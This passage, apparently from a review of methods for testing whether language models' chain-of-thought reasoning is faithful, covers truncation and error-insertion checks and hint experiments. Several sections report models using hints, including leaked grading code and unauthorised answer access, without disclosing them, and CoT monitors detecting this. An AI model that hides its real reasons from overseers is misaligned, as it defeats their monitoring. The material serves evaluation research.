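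Sprague and colleagues compared scores with and without reasoning on each dataset, whereas Raman and colleagues compared scores on the same questions with and without options. Removing the options from a question that needs little calculation doesn't add any, so there is no reason to expect a large gain from reasoning. But adding options to a question that does need calculation gives the model ways to avoid some of it. Sprague and colleagues couldn't have seen this effect because they didn't test the same questions in both formats.

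Answer options don't remove the need for reasoning altogether. GPT-4o still gained roughly 23 points from chain of thought on the MMLU questions with an equals sign, which are all multiple-choice.

Lei and colleagues did change the format while keeping the questions the same. They took questions with numerical answers from MMLU and MMLU-Pro and gave them to Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode off:

| Format | Accuracy | Replies with only an answer | Replies with visible reasoning |
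|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: is this proposed answer correct? | 78.9% | 62.5% | 36.9% |
| Multiple choice | 77.8% | 10.5% | 87.0% |
| Free response | 52.6% | 0% | 90.1% |

The model scored 25 points lower without the options, even though it wrote out reasoning about as often. By Raman and colleagues' formula, its exploitation would be 13 points if every question had four options and 20 points if every question had ten. The real figure should be in between, since MMLU questions have four options and MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten.

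The model may write more in free response even when it doesn't need to. When told to give only the final answer to the rectangle question, Qwen3-32B replied with just the letter in the multiple-choice version but wrote out the whole solution in the free-response version. But when the researchers started its reply with "The answer is", it gave 50 immediately. It could answer directly in both formats, so the question would be a poor choice for a faithfulness test on this model even without the options.

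Lei and colleagues also made four models answer directly on larger benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 9 points on yes-or-no questions, 18 on multiple choice and 51 on free response. These figures don't isolate the effect of format, because the free-response benchmarks were GSM8K and MATH, and models gain most from written reasoning in mathematics anyway.

### Remedies and their costs

Free-response questions with integer answers are best where the subject allows them, because they give the model no answer choices to eliminate, check or round to. If the answers are spread evenly from 0 to 999, a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. Integer answers also avoid arguments about rounding and wording. METR also switched to free response in its hint tests.

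A free-response question should not limit the answer to a few choices. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a problem from MATH, a free-response benchmark, that asks which of five runners had the highest average speed. The problem is in effect multiple choice, with the five names as options. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 already gave its eventual answer a probability of 0.97 at the first step, then worked out all the speeds correctly over ten more steps. Asking for the highest average speed instead of the runner's name would remove the options.

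Free response restricts the choice of questions. When Raman and colleagues removed MMLU-Pro questions that didn't make sense without options, such as those containing "which of the following", 7,130 of the 12,032 remained. Accuracy also falls without options, which leaves fewer correct answers to test. This loss matters less because the model could reach many of the missing answers only with help from the options.

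A person or another model has to grade free-text answers, and this can work well. In the study of news chatbots, three graders agreed on 94.7% of the answers.

A second remedy is to have the model reason before it sees the options. *STEER-ME* (2025), an economics benchmark that Raman also worked on, calls this the "hidden" version. It works only if the model then picks an option without further reasoning. The researchers didn't use it for OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons and would have reasoned again after seeing the options. With Qwen3 models, a tester can turn thinking off before showing the options.

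The second step, picking an option, also adds errors. Raman and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B reached the right answer and then picked the wrong option only 0.78% of the time, but Qwen2.5-32B did so 67.5% of the time. If the tester can grade the answer that the model reaches before seeing the options, it is simpler to use that answer and never show the options. Hiding the options until the model has answered is mainly useful when free answers are hard to grade.

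Adding "none of the above" makes elimination less reliable. In Raman and colleagues' version, the new option replaced the right answer in a quarter of four-option questions and a wrong answer in the rest, so a model that always picked it would score 25%. When the question was withheld, this change cut reasoning models' lead over other models from 12.6 points to 5.3. The reasoning models often treated the task as a trick question, and they picked the new option 56% of the time.

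With the question included, most reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower than with the ordinary options. When the right answer was missing, the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported this only 58% of the time and otherwise chose a wrong option. This remedy is easy to apply, but the right answer is still on the list in three-quarters of the questions. In the remaining quarter, a model can be right by accident if it reaches a wrong answer that isn't listed.

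Adding more options reduces lucky guesses but doesn't remove the cues in the options. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so the chance of guessing correctly can be as low as 10%. Raman and colleagues rescaled the scores models got from the options alone so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. With ten options, a raw score of 19% becomes (10 × 0.19 − 1) / 9 = 0.10. Most models scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU by this measure, but two Mistral models scored higher. Reasoning models also got more from MMLU-Pro's options than other models got from MMLU's, so harder options may offer less protection as models improve.

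A tester who has to use multiple choice can show the model only the answer options, then drop or rewrite any item it still reliably gets right. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger give the example of a question about demonstrating an exothermic reaction, with four options: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Seeing only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model could no longer find the answer without the question. The rewritten item still needs a no-reasoning baseline, because a model that sees the question may already know that burning gas gives off heat.

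## Checking that the answer depends on the written steps

The reasoning gain compares results with all of the written text to results with none of it, so even a large gain can't show which sentences the model used. A ten-line solution may contain one line that the model needed and nine that restate the question, announce a plan or check the result. To find out which lines the model used, a tester has to remove or alter one step at a time and see how often the answer changes. This frequency is called step reliance.

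### How to run the checks

A truncation check cuts the reasoning short:

1. Split the CoT into steps, usually sentences.
2. Give the model the question and only the first step, add an answer stem such as "The answer is", and record the answer.
3. Repeat with the first two steps, the first three, and so on.
4. Work out how often each shortened version gives the same answer as the full CoT.

An error-insertion check puts an error in one step of the written reasoning. The tester can then delete everything after that step and let the model continue writing, but the model may correct the error. If the tester instead keeps the original later steps and asks for the answer, the model may copy the correct result from one of them.

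In the six-step calculation that starts with 17, the model writes 102, 67, 268, 326, 163 and 1,141. Suppose the tester changes 268 to 270, deletes the steps after it and lets the model continue. If the model uses the altered line, it will write 328, 164 and 1,148. An answer of 1,148 is much better evidence that the model used the line than some other change in the answer, because a model confused by the edit could give any wrong number. With generated problems, a program can work out the implied answer in advance.

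The most common problem with these checks is a sentence that gives away the answer. Lanham and colleagues noticed that their model almost always stated its answer in the last steps of its CoT, and *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) notes that models reading a chain of reasoning tend to follow its stated answer, especially small models. If the tester deletes the third step but leaves "So the total is 42", the model can copy the 42. The tester therefore has to remove every sentence that states the answer before the check begins.

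After editing the written steps, the tester should also make the model answer immediately, unless the goal is to see whether it can correct an error. If the model can write more before answering, it can solve the problem again from the question, and the edit will seem to have had no effect.

Running the unaltered text through the same procedure gives a baseline. If the answer changes 8% of the time without any edit, a change rate of 11% after an edit is weak evidence that the answer depends on the edited text.

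Finally, somebody has to read the raw outputs, because token limits and faulty answer extraction can distort the results. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a limit of 1,024 tokens made thinking appear to reduce a model's tendency to commit to a wrong answer. Of the 35 outputs with no recorded commitment, 31 had run out of tokens mid-thought, and the apparent benefit disappeared when the limit rose to 4,096. Faulty answer extraction can distort results even more. Basu and Chakraborty's program mistakenly picked up topic words from the middle of the reasoning, so they at first found that removing a sentence changed Claude Opus's news-topic labels 73% of the time. After they fixed the program, the figure was 3.5%.

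### The founding study

Lanham and colleagues developed most of these checks in 2023. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight multiple-choice tasks that they expected to benefit from reasoning, and collected 100 CoTs for each question. The CoTs were short, averaging four sentences. The researchers then tried four interventions:

- **Truncation.** They cut the CoT after each sentence and asked for an answer.
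- **Added mistakes.** A second model rewrote one sentence with an error in it, and the original model continued from there. At least 80% of the mistakes were plausible.
- **Paraphrasing.** A model that couldn't see the question reworded the beginning of the CoT, and the original model continued. Accuracy hardly changed, so the exact wording probably wasn't carrying hidden information.
- **Filler.** They replaced the CoT with dots, which, as mentioned earlier, didn't help.

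To summarise the first two, they plotted how often the model's answer matched its full-CoT answer against how much of the CoT was intact. The area over the curve (AOC) is the area between the curve and 100%, so it is 0 if the answer never changes. Suppose a model's answers match 40% of the time with none of a four-sentence CoT, 50% with one sentence, 60% with two, 80% with three and 100% with all four. The gaps from 100% are 60, 50, 40, 20 and 0 points, which gives an AOC of about 0.35.

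| Task | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT | Gain in points | AOC, truncation | AOC, added mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 3.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | 71% | 66% | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 4.4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
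| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 2.7 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 2.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy | 96% | 96% | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

As one would expect, the chain of thought changed the model's answer far more often on AQuA than on ARC Easy. The model needed its reasoning for AQuA's algebra problems, and its answer changed more than 60% of the time. It barely needed any for ARC Easy's simple science questions, and its answer hardly ever changed.

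LogiQA is an exception, with the second-highest AOC even though reasoning improved accuracy by only one percentage point. Lanham and colleagues conclude that a task's accuracy gain doesn't predict its AOC well, and suggest that a CoT may be faithful even when it doesn't help. Across the eight tasks, the correlation between the gain and the truncation AOC is about 0.7, but it falls to about −0.1 when AQuA is excluded.

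The model could have had a high AOC on LogiQA without reasoning well. At 42% accuracy, it had probably given several options similar probabilities on many questions, so almost any extra text could change its answer. Some changes would correct wrong answers and others would replace right ones, leaving accuracy about the same.

The researchers also compared models of different sizes using a simpler measure, which was how often the answer with a full CoT differed from the direct answer. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six tasks, it changed its answer more often than models of any other size, including smaller ones, which gained little or nothing from reasoning.

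They repeated the comparison on sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, each with two or three digits, where the model had to produce the answer itself. Larger models changed their answers less often than smaller ones, and models of every size changed their answers less often on easier sums. We would expect this if CoTs matter most for problems near the limit of what a model can do.

### Does the measure just track accuracy?

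The AOC falls almost steadily as accuracy without a CoT rises. Some of this fall is unavoidable. On ARC Easy, the model was wrong 4% of the time with a CoT and 4% of the time without one, so its two answers could differ on at most 8% of the questions, and the AOC could not have been high however carefully the model reasoned.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, raised a related objection after testing the simpler measure on three other families of models. Some small models nearly always pick the same answer letter, so their answers are the same with and without a CoT. The measure therefore makes their reasoning look post-hoc, when in fact they can't do the task.

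To correct for this, they measured how often a model giving direct answers picked the same letter after they had shuffled the options. They then divided:

normalised score = (share of answers that are the same with and without a CoT) / (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling)

A higher score suggests that the CoT matters less. The normalised score correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74), while the original measure barely correlated with it (R² = 0.025). The researchers doubt that a measure so closely tied to accuracy can be informative about faithfulness, and they advise against using answer changes to assess it.

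Some of that correlation comes from the correction itself. Consider two extreme models on questions with four options. One always picks A, so both shares are 100% and its score is 1. The other is always right, with or without a CoT, so its first share is also 100%. But shuffling leaves the right option under the same letter only 25% of the time, so its score is 4. Both models give the same answers with and without a CoT, and the more accurate one scores higher only because of how the formula treats accuracy.

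The objection still applies to comparing whole benchmarks or models by how often a CoT changes the answer. It is much weaker when a tester keeps only items that the model gets wrong when answering directly and right when reasoning first. Removing the whole CoT changes the answer to all of these items by definition, so how often the answer changes is no longer informative. The tester still needs to measure how the answer responds when part of the CoT is missing or wrong.

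Bentham and colleagues partly confirmed the findings on model size. Larger Llama 2 models changed their answers less often, with or without the correction. Pythia models seemed to rely on their CoTs most at about 1 billion parameters, but the correction removed much of that pattern. Bentham and colleagues didn't reproduce the effect of making sums harder. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 changed its answers most often for both two-digit and three-digit numbers. However, they compared only three sizes, so they could easily have missed a difference.

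### Inserted errors on easy and hard tasks

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted errors into Gemma 2 9B's chains of thought, using questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered a step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The seven kinds of error included a changed number, a reversed conclusion and a confident claim that a wrong option was correct.

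The model followed errors to a wrong final answer more often on harder tasks. This happened in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (where its ordinary accuracy was 86.5%), 22.3% on MMLU (74.8%) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (57.9%).

The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because the scoring program marked some correct answers wrong. Two people checked a random sample by hand and put the rate at about 24%. The sample had only 60 cases across all three datasets, but the datasets ranked in the same order, with 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K.

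The main comparison also has a flaw that Jia and Mu point out themselves. They had used changed numbers and operators only on GSM8K, and false statements only on the other two, so the difference could have come from the kind of error. They therefore ran the missing combinations, using the multi-step arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard as the hard task:

| Inserted error | GSM8K | Multi-step arithmetic |
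|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The hard task had a much higher rate for the same kind of error. Changing the size of the numerical errors changed the rates by no more than about four points within either task. In a statistical model covering 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%.

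The kind of error can matter more than that last figure suggests. On multi-step arithmetic, a numerical error changed the answer more than three times as often as a false statement did. On counting and true-or-false logic problems from the same benchmark, numerical errors had slightly less effect than false statements, presumably because the numbers weren't part of the work. An error-insertion check therefore has to put the error in something the model is calculating.

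The comparison isn't perfectly matched either, since GSM8K consists of word problems and the hard task is pure arithmetic. The MMLU results help because all the questions have the same format. The share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, though the latter had only 54 continuations. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) similarly predicts that challenging datasets will produce more steps that influence the outcome.

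These results support choosing problems that are hard for the model, but they don't show that the model needed its CoT. Jia and Mu measured difficulty by accuracy with written reasoning and kept every question the model got right that way. The model could presumably have answered some of those directly. A model is also easier to mislead on a task it is weak at, as in the earlier example where a leftover sentence leads the model to answer "Sydney".

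How often a model follows errors also depends on its training. Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three datasets and followed errors more often: 12.4% of the time on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was also less accurate than Gemma, but it followed errors only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% of the time. The researchers suggest that reasoning training makes a model more likely to check its work. If so, letting such a model continue its reasoning mostly tests how well it repairs errors. A tester who wants to know whether the model uses a line should ask for the answer straight away.

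### Why a model can ignore a wrong step

Written reasoning greatly improves scores on GSM8K, yet Gemma followed fewer than 4% of the errors inserted into its chain of thought on that benchmark. This result has several possible explanations even if the model did use its chain of thought to reach its answers.

A model that can't do a whole calculation without writing may still be able to do one or two steps that way. In the six-operation calculation starting with 17, changing 268 to 270 leaves the previous result, 67, on the page, and the instruction to multiply by 4 is still in the question. The model can work out 67 × 4 directly, ignore the 270 and write 326.

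A chain of thought may also state the same result in several places. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that intervening on one step at a time had little effect, even when the step was important. It attributes this to redundancy, meaning that the model could recover the answer from other steps.

Two complete routes to the answer are enough to bring a model's step reliance down to zero, because if the tester damages one, the model can use the other. Basu and Chakraborty nevertheless reject redundancy as an explanation for very low step reliance. They reason that if a model has k independent routes, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so step reliance should be at most 1/k. They conclude that GPT-5.4's step reliance of 0.1% on film reviews would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. This reverses the inequality,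 since their bound implies that the model has at most 1,000 routes and could have only two.

An altered step may also come too late to affect the answer. When Scalena and colleagues altered half of the numbers GPT-OSS-20B had written before settling on its answer, it kept that answer 27% of the time. When they altered half of the numbers it wrote afterward, it kept the answer 72% of the time. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer.

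Averages can also hide an essential step. In the typical GPT-OSS-20B solution to a MATH problem, one sentence raised the model's confidence 4.6 times as much as the next most important sentence. If a CoT has 20 sentences and only one of them changes the answer when removed, its average step reliance is 5%. It makes sense to report both the average and how many CoTs contain at least one such step.

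Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, designed a score that takes some account of redundancy. They slightly change the numbers in a step and measure how much this alters the model's confidence in its original answer. They do this once with the earlier steps intact, and once after changing the numbers in all the earlier steps as well. The score is the average size of the two effects:

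score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose a line restates a result the model has already written. Altering the line might lower the model's confidence only from 0.95 to 0.94, because the original result is still there. If the earlier steps are altered too, confidence might be 0.70 with the correct line and 0.15 without it. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.01 + 0.55) = 0.28, whereas the ordinary check would have measured only the drop of 0.01.

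Many steps still score close to zero. On MATH, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from another model's chains of thought, the model kept most of its accuracy, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. Many steps therefore seem dispensable, although that may be partly because strong models can solve many MATH problems without written steps.

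A tester who finds low step reliance on a task with a large gain can make the edits harder to avoid:

- Change a result everywhere it appears, and carry the change through the later steps so that the text stays consistent.
- Cut the text immediately after the altered step and ask for the answer.
- Remove groups of steps that contain the same information instead of one sentence at a time.
- Report results separately for steps before and after the answer settles.

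With an open-weight model, the tester can also change the model's internal activations. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) replaced the activations at the CoT tokens with activations from a run without a CoT, and compared the effect with that of replacing activations elsewhere. On StrategyQA, several models showed almost no specific dependence on the CoT tokens. On GSM8K, dependence tended to be greater for problems that required more computation. The samples were small, with just 20 questions shown for some models. A result near zero is also ambiguous, because the model may have copied what it needed from the CoT to other positions in an earlier layer.

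### Looking at gain and step reliance together

Basu and Chakraborty classify each pairing of a model and a task by whether its reasoning gain is above 20 points and whether its step reliance is above 20%. They call the reasoning genuine if both are high, scaffolding if only the gain is high, and decorative if both are low. Of 22 pairings, seven were genuine, six scaffolding and nine decorative, and none had high step reliance without a high gain.

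Their main example of scaffolding is the Kimi-K2.5 result on GSM8K described earlier, which had a gain of 94 points and step reliance of 1%. Kimi's CoTs averaged 5.5 steps, so at most about 8% of them contained a sentence whose removal changed the answer. Nemotron-Ultra on the same problems is an example of genuine reasoning, with a gain of 43 points and step reliance of 89%.

The distinction is useful, but neither example is very convincing. Kimi's direct score of 2% was already doubtful, and it is more so because Kimi recovered its answer 91% of the time when shown the question with just one sentence of its CoT. One sentence out of five or six can't usually contain that much of the solution. More likely, Kimi solved the problem again in its reply, which would also explain why deleting a sentence made no difference. A sentence stating the answer may also often have stayed in, because the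 researchers discarded only fragments shorter than 15 characters.

Nemotron's accuracy with a chain of thought was only 43% on grade-school problems that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 could solve 91% of the time. Something was probably wrong with Nemotron's outputs, and unusable outputs can be mistaken for changed answers.

The problem is clearest in the results for OpenAI's o4-mini, which had the highest combined score in the study. When it labelled film reviews as positive or negative, removing a sentence from its reasoning changed the label 88% of the time, and shuffling the sentences changed it 91% of the time. Given the review and one sentence of reasoning, o4-mini reproduced its original label only 1.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing, so it probably returned no usable label in most of these tests. The paper's conclusion that reinforcement learning makes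 reasoning faithful depends heavily on this model.

Written steps can affect the answer without improving accuracy, because they can change right answers to wrong ones. This counts against another argument by Basu and Chakraborty, that the empty category supports their scheme because a CoT must help if its steps matter. In the 2023 study, LogiQA had almost no gain from CoT, yet the model's answers often changed when the text did. Their scheme would also class AQuA, the best task in that study, as one where reasoning doesn't help, despite its gain of 15.3 points. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, models that ended up with a wrong answer were rarely locked into it from the start. This happened in 1% to 3% of responses for ordinary models and 12.4% for a thinking model.

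Lewis-Lim and colleagues provide further evidence from what they call soft reasoning, such as commonsense questions, murder mysteries and law-exam problems. Earlier research had found little gain from CoT on most of these tasks. Models distilled from a stronger model's reasoning changed their initial answers far more often than other models did, and their confidence in the final answer tended to jump near the end of the CoT, often at the last step. The confidence of ordinary instruction-tuned models mostly stayed flat, except on harder questions such as those in GPQA.

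The distilled models often corrected early mistakes, so they benefited from writing out their reasoning. But the instruction-tuned models often reached the same final accuracy while hardly relying on their own CoTs. The distilled models may have needed the written reasoning because they were less certain to begin with.

A flat line doesn't prove that the CoT had no function. Lewis-Lim and colleagues note that a model might consider other answers and then return to its first choice. In QwQ-32B, confidence moved noticeably during the reasoning even when the answer stayed the same. Recording the probability of each answer picks up movement that counting changed answers would miss.

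A tester can use the two measures together to decide what to do with a set of problems:

| Reasoning gain | Step reliance | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | High | The model needs the text and uses particular steps. AQuA came closest to this in the 2023 study. | Use the problems. Confirm that altered steps lead to the answers they imply, and that unusable outputs aren't counted as changes. |
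| Large | Low | The model repairs errors, finds the same result elsewhere or had settled its answer before the altered step. The direct score may also be wrong. | Recheck the no-reasoning baseline. Remove stated answers, make consistent edits and demand an immediate answer. Don't call the CoT unfaithful unless the result survives all of this. |
| Small | High | The model is unsure and the text tips it either way, as may have happened on LogiQA, or the text misleads it. | Measure how often answers change without any edit. Keep only the items that the model reliably solves with reasoning and not without it, then repeat the check. |
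| Small | Low | The model can answer directly, as on ARC Easy. | Discard the problems, or add steps until direct answers fail. |

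## Building hint tests in which using the hint takes work

Hint tests need hints that the model can't use without written reasoning, whereas perturbation tests need questions that it can't answer without written reasoning. Choosing a hard question doesn't guarantee that the hint is hard to use, because if the hint states the answer, the model doesn't have to solve the question.

Suppose the question is a hard competition problem whose answer is 1,141, and the experimenter adds one of two hints. The first is a statement that a professor thinks the answer is 1,141. The second is a line from a grading script that accepts an answer only if it equals ((17 × 6 − 35) × 4 + 58) / 2 × 7, which is the six-step calculation that the model gets wrong when it answers directly. The model can copy the professor's number however hard the problem is, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. To use the script,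 it has to calculate 102, 67, 268, 326 and 163 before it can answer 1,141, and it probably has to do so in its CoT.

### Easy hints on hard questions

The standard experiment with easy hints is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA with six types of hint, some pointing to the right answer and some to a wrong one:

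- a professor's opinion
- an answer that the model had supposedly given earlier
- a visual mark beside one of the options
- made-up metadata that included the answer
- leaked grading code
- a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer and could decide whether to use it

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. For the class of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1.

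The CoTs that omitted the hints were longer on average, so the models didn't leave them out to save space. The models tended to disclose hints less often on harder questions, so difficult questions don't seem to make up for hints that are easy to use. METR later tried the professor, metadata and grading-code hints on three models, and all three could read the answer off directly at least 99% of the time.

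An easy hint can influence a long CoT without appearing in it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) examined 40 CoTs in which a 14-billion-parameter model had followed a wrong hint without mentioning it. The researchers pasted the beginning of each CoT under the same question with the hint removed, and had the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, so there was no single step where the model had to mention it.

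Chen and colleagues also tested whether training on harder tasks would increase disclosure. They trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on challenging mathematics and coding problems, rewarding it for correct answers. Disclosure at first rose in relative terms by 63% on one evaluation and 41% on another, but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, even with much more training. This is unsurprising if disclosure depends on how hard the hint is to use. The training may have taught the model to rely on its CoT for hard problems, but the test hints were still as easy to use as before.

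In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test scenarios they mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that none of these tasks was hard enough to require a CoT, and that on harder tasks, a model might be unable to leave out its real reasoning.

Rewarding a model for relying on its CoT may make it acknowledge hints more often than rewarding correct answers alone. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, gave a small Gemma model a larger reward when shuffling the steps of its CoT made its correct answer less likely. The trained model still left out most of the hints that had changed its answer, but it acknowledged 34.0% of them, compared with 20.2% for the best of the other training methods they tried.

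### METR's harder hints

In August 2025, METR repeated part of this work with hints that ranged from trivial to hard. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B as follows:

1. It collected 199 difficult mathematics problems and rewrote them so that every answer was a positive integer. If the original answer was a fraction, for example, the new problem asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator.
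2. For each model, it kept only the problems that the model got wrong in all ten tries without a hint.
3. It wrote 131 hints. It made 90 of them by combining 15 formats, such as metadata or a program's output, with six ways of giving the number, such as stating it or describing a calculation. It wrote the other 41 by hand.
4. It measured how well each model could work out each hint with a direct answer.
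5. It dropped any hint that the model couldn't work out at least 95% of the time with written reasoning.
6. It gave the models the problems and hints together, and kept the hints that they used reliably.
7. It had OpenAI's o3 judge whether each CoT was faithful.

The second step matters because a model may get a question right on a second try without a hint. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the GPQA questions twice without hints, the model got 52 wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. If the second try had included a correct hint, an experimenter could have mistaken those 16 answers for undisclosed use of the hint. Requiring ten failures makes this mistake much less likely.

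One of the handwritten hints is an email exchange about a brainteaser. The puzzle is to find the original length of a piece of pasta, given that a donkey ate 3 inches of it and 8 inches are left. A colleague replies that adding 4 to the solution gives the target answer. The model has to find the puzzle in the email, work out that the pasta was 11 inches long, and add 4 to get 15.

The fourth step is to run a no-reasoning baseline for the hint. METR showed the model 100 versions of the hint that pointed to different answers, without the mathematics problem, and told it to output only an integer. The share of outputs that match the hinted answer approximates the model's credence in that answer, which is the probability it gives the answer before writing any reasoning. The hint is trivial for that model if the credence is 99% or more, and requires reasoning if the credence is 1% or less.

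The sixth step was difficult because the models often ignored the hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time and kept working on the mathematics problem. Studying only the few runs in which it used a hint could bias the results, for instance if it mostly used hints it could read at a glance. METR therefore labelled the mathematics problem "unsolvable" and the hint "solvable" in the prompt, and kept hints that the Claude models used at least 95% of the time. For Qwen, it had to accept hints used 60% to 70% of the time. This solved the missing-data problem, but the models were now following instructions to use the hint, which may have made them more willing to write about it.

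Among 21,272 runs with hints that required reasoning, METR found three in which the model plausibly neither showed how it worked out the hint nor mentioned it. Even these may have been labelling errors, because a model that fails a problem ten times can still solve it on a later try. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of passing the filter, which requires ten failures in a row.

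In one odd run, the hint gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 59. The model's CoT discussed a problem about sets of integers, tried a few small sets and stopped partway. The model then answered 113, which is correct because the sentence has 54 characters, but its CoT did not mention counting them.

The model may have worked out the hint while writing about something else, with its CoT serving as filler. METR notes that a model with a 1% chance of solving the hint at each token could try 1,000 times in a CoT of 1,000 tokens. Filler made no significant difference in METR's early trials, but given Greenblatt's later results with newer models, the baseline for a hint should also include filler.

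The 21,272 runs also reuse a small set of hints. On average, only about 55 hints required reasoning, and many of those came from the same templates. Each appeared with about 100 mathematics problems, three models and six prompts. If models would hide their use of 3% of all such hints, a random set of 55 would have about a 19% chance of including none of that 3% (0.97⁵⁵ ≈ 0.19).

### What counts as disclosing a hint

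The figure of three runs depends on how METR defined faithfulness. Under its strict definition, the CoT has to acknowledge that the model used the hint. Under its relaxed definition, the CoT can either acknowledge the hint or show every major step in working it out. The difference is clear in METR's examples for the hint "answer is 7 + 8 * 2":

| What the CoT contains | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
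| The model saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, gets 16, then adds 7 to get 23. | Unfaithful | Faithful |
| The image seems to indicate that the answer is 23 (the hint is an image). | Faithful | Faithful |
| Divine inspiration tells the model that the answer is 23. | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |

The models reliably showed the calculation but didn't reliably say where it came from, so by the strict definition they were not reliably faithful, even with complex hints. By the relaxed definition, the judge found every model faithful more than 97% of the time once its credence in a hint was 70% or lower.

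The high score under the relaxed definition comes partly from the test's design. If a model can't work out a hint without writing, and it gives the hinted answer, it has probably written something that helped. The experiment still had to show that a reader could recognise the working, since the model might have written it in a form nobody else could follow. But a high score under this definition doesn't show that the model is open about its reasons.

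Someone monitoring a model may only need to see the calculation to tell that it used a hint. METR showed o3 the mathematics problem and the model's CoT, but not the hint, and had it decide whether the model had solved the problem itself or used outside help. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a hint and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. The detection rate was about 99% even for trivial hints. These figures are probably too good, because the prompts that made models use the hints also made many of the CoTs look strange. They still suggest that a CoT can reveal the use of a hint even when the model doesn't acknowledge it.

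The choice of criterion matters at least as much for easy hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with Chen and colleagues' six types of hint. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the hints 74.8% of the time, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) then applied three automatic judges to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found disclosure in 74.4% of them, a keyword search backed up by a panel of models in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.7%.

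The judges disagreed most about hints in which a person suggested an answer. The combined method counted 97.3% of these cases as disclosed, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. Nearly all of the difference came from CoTs that mentioned the suggestion but, in Claude's judgement, didn't treat it as a reason for the answer. The choice of judge also changed how the models ranked, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 according to the combined method and seventh according to Claude.

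Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a CoT that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. As evidence, they generated many CoTs for each question and calculated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 CoTs. When the hint was metadata or a visual mark, generating more CoTs hardly raised the chance.

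The distinction is reasonable, but the 90% is less impressive than it sounds. If each CoT had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time, but someone reading a single CoT would usually learn nothing about the hint.

### Whether models disclose hints they could use silently

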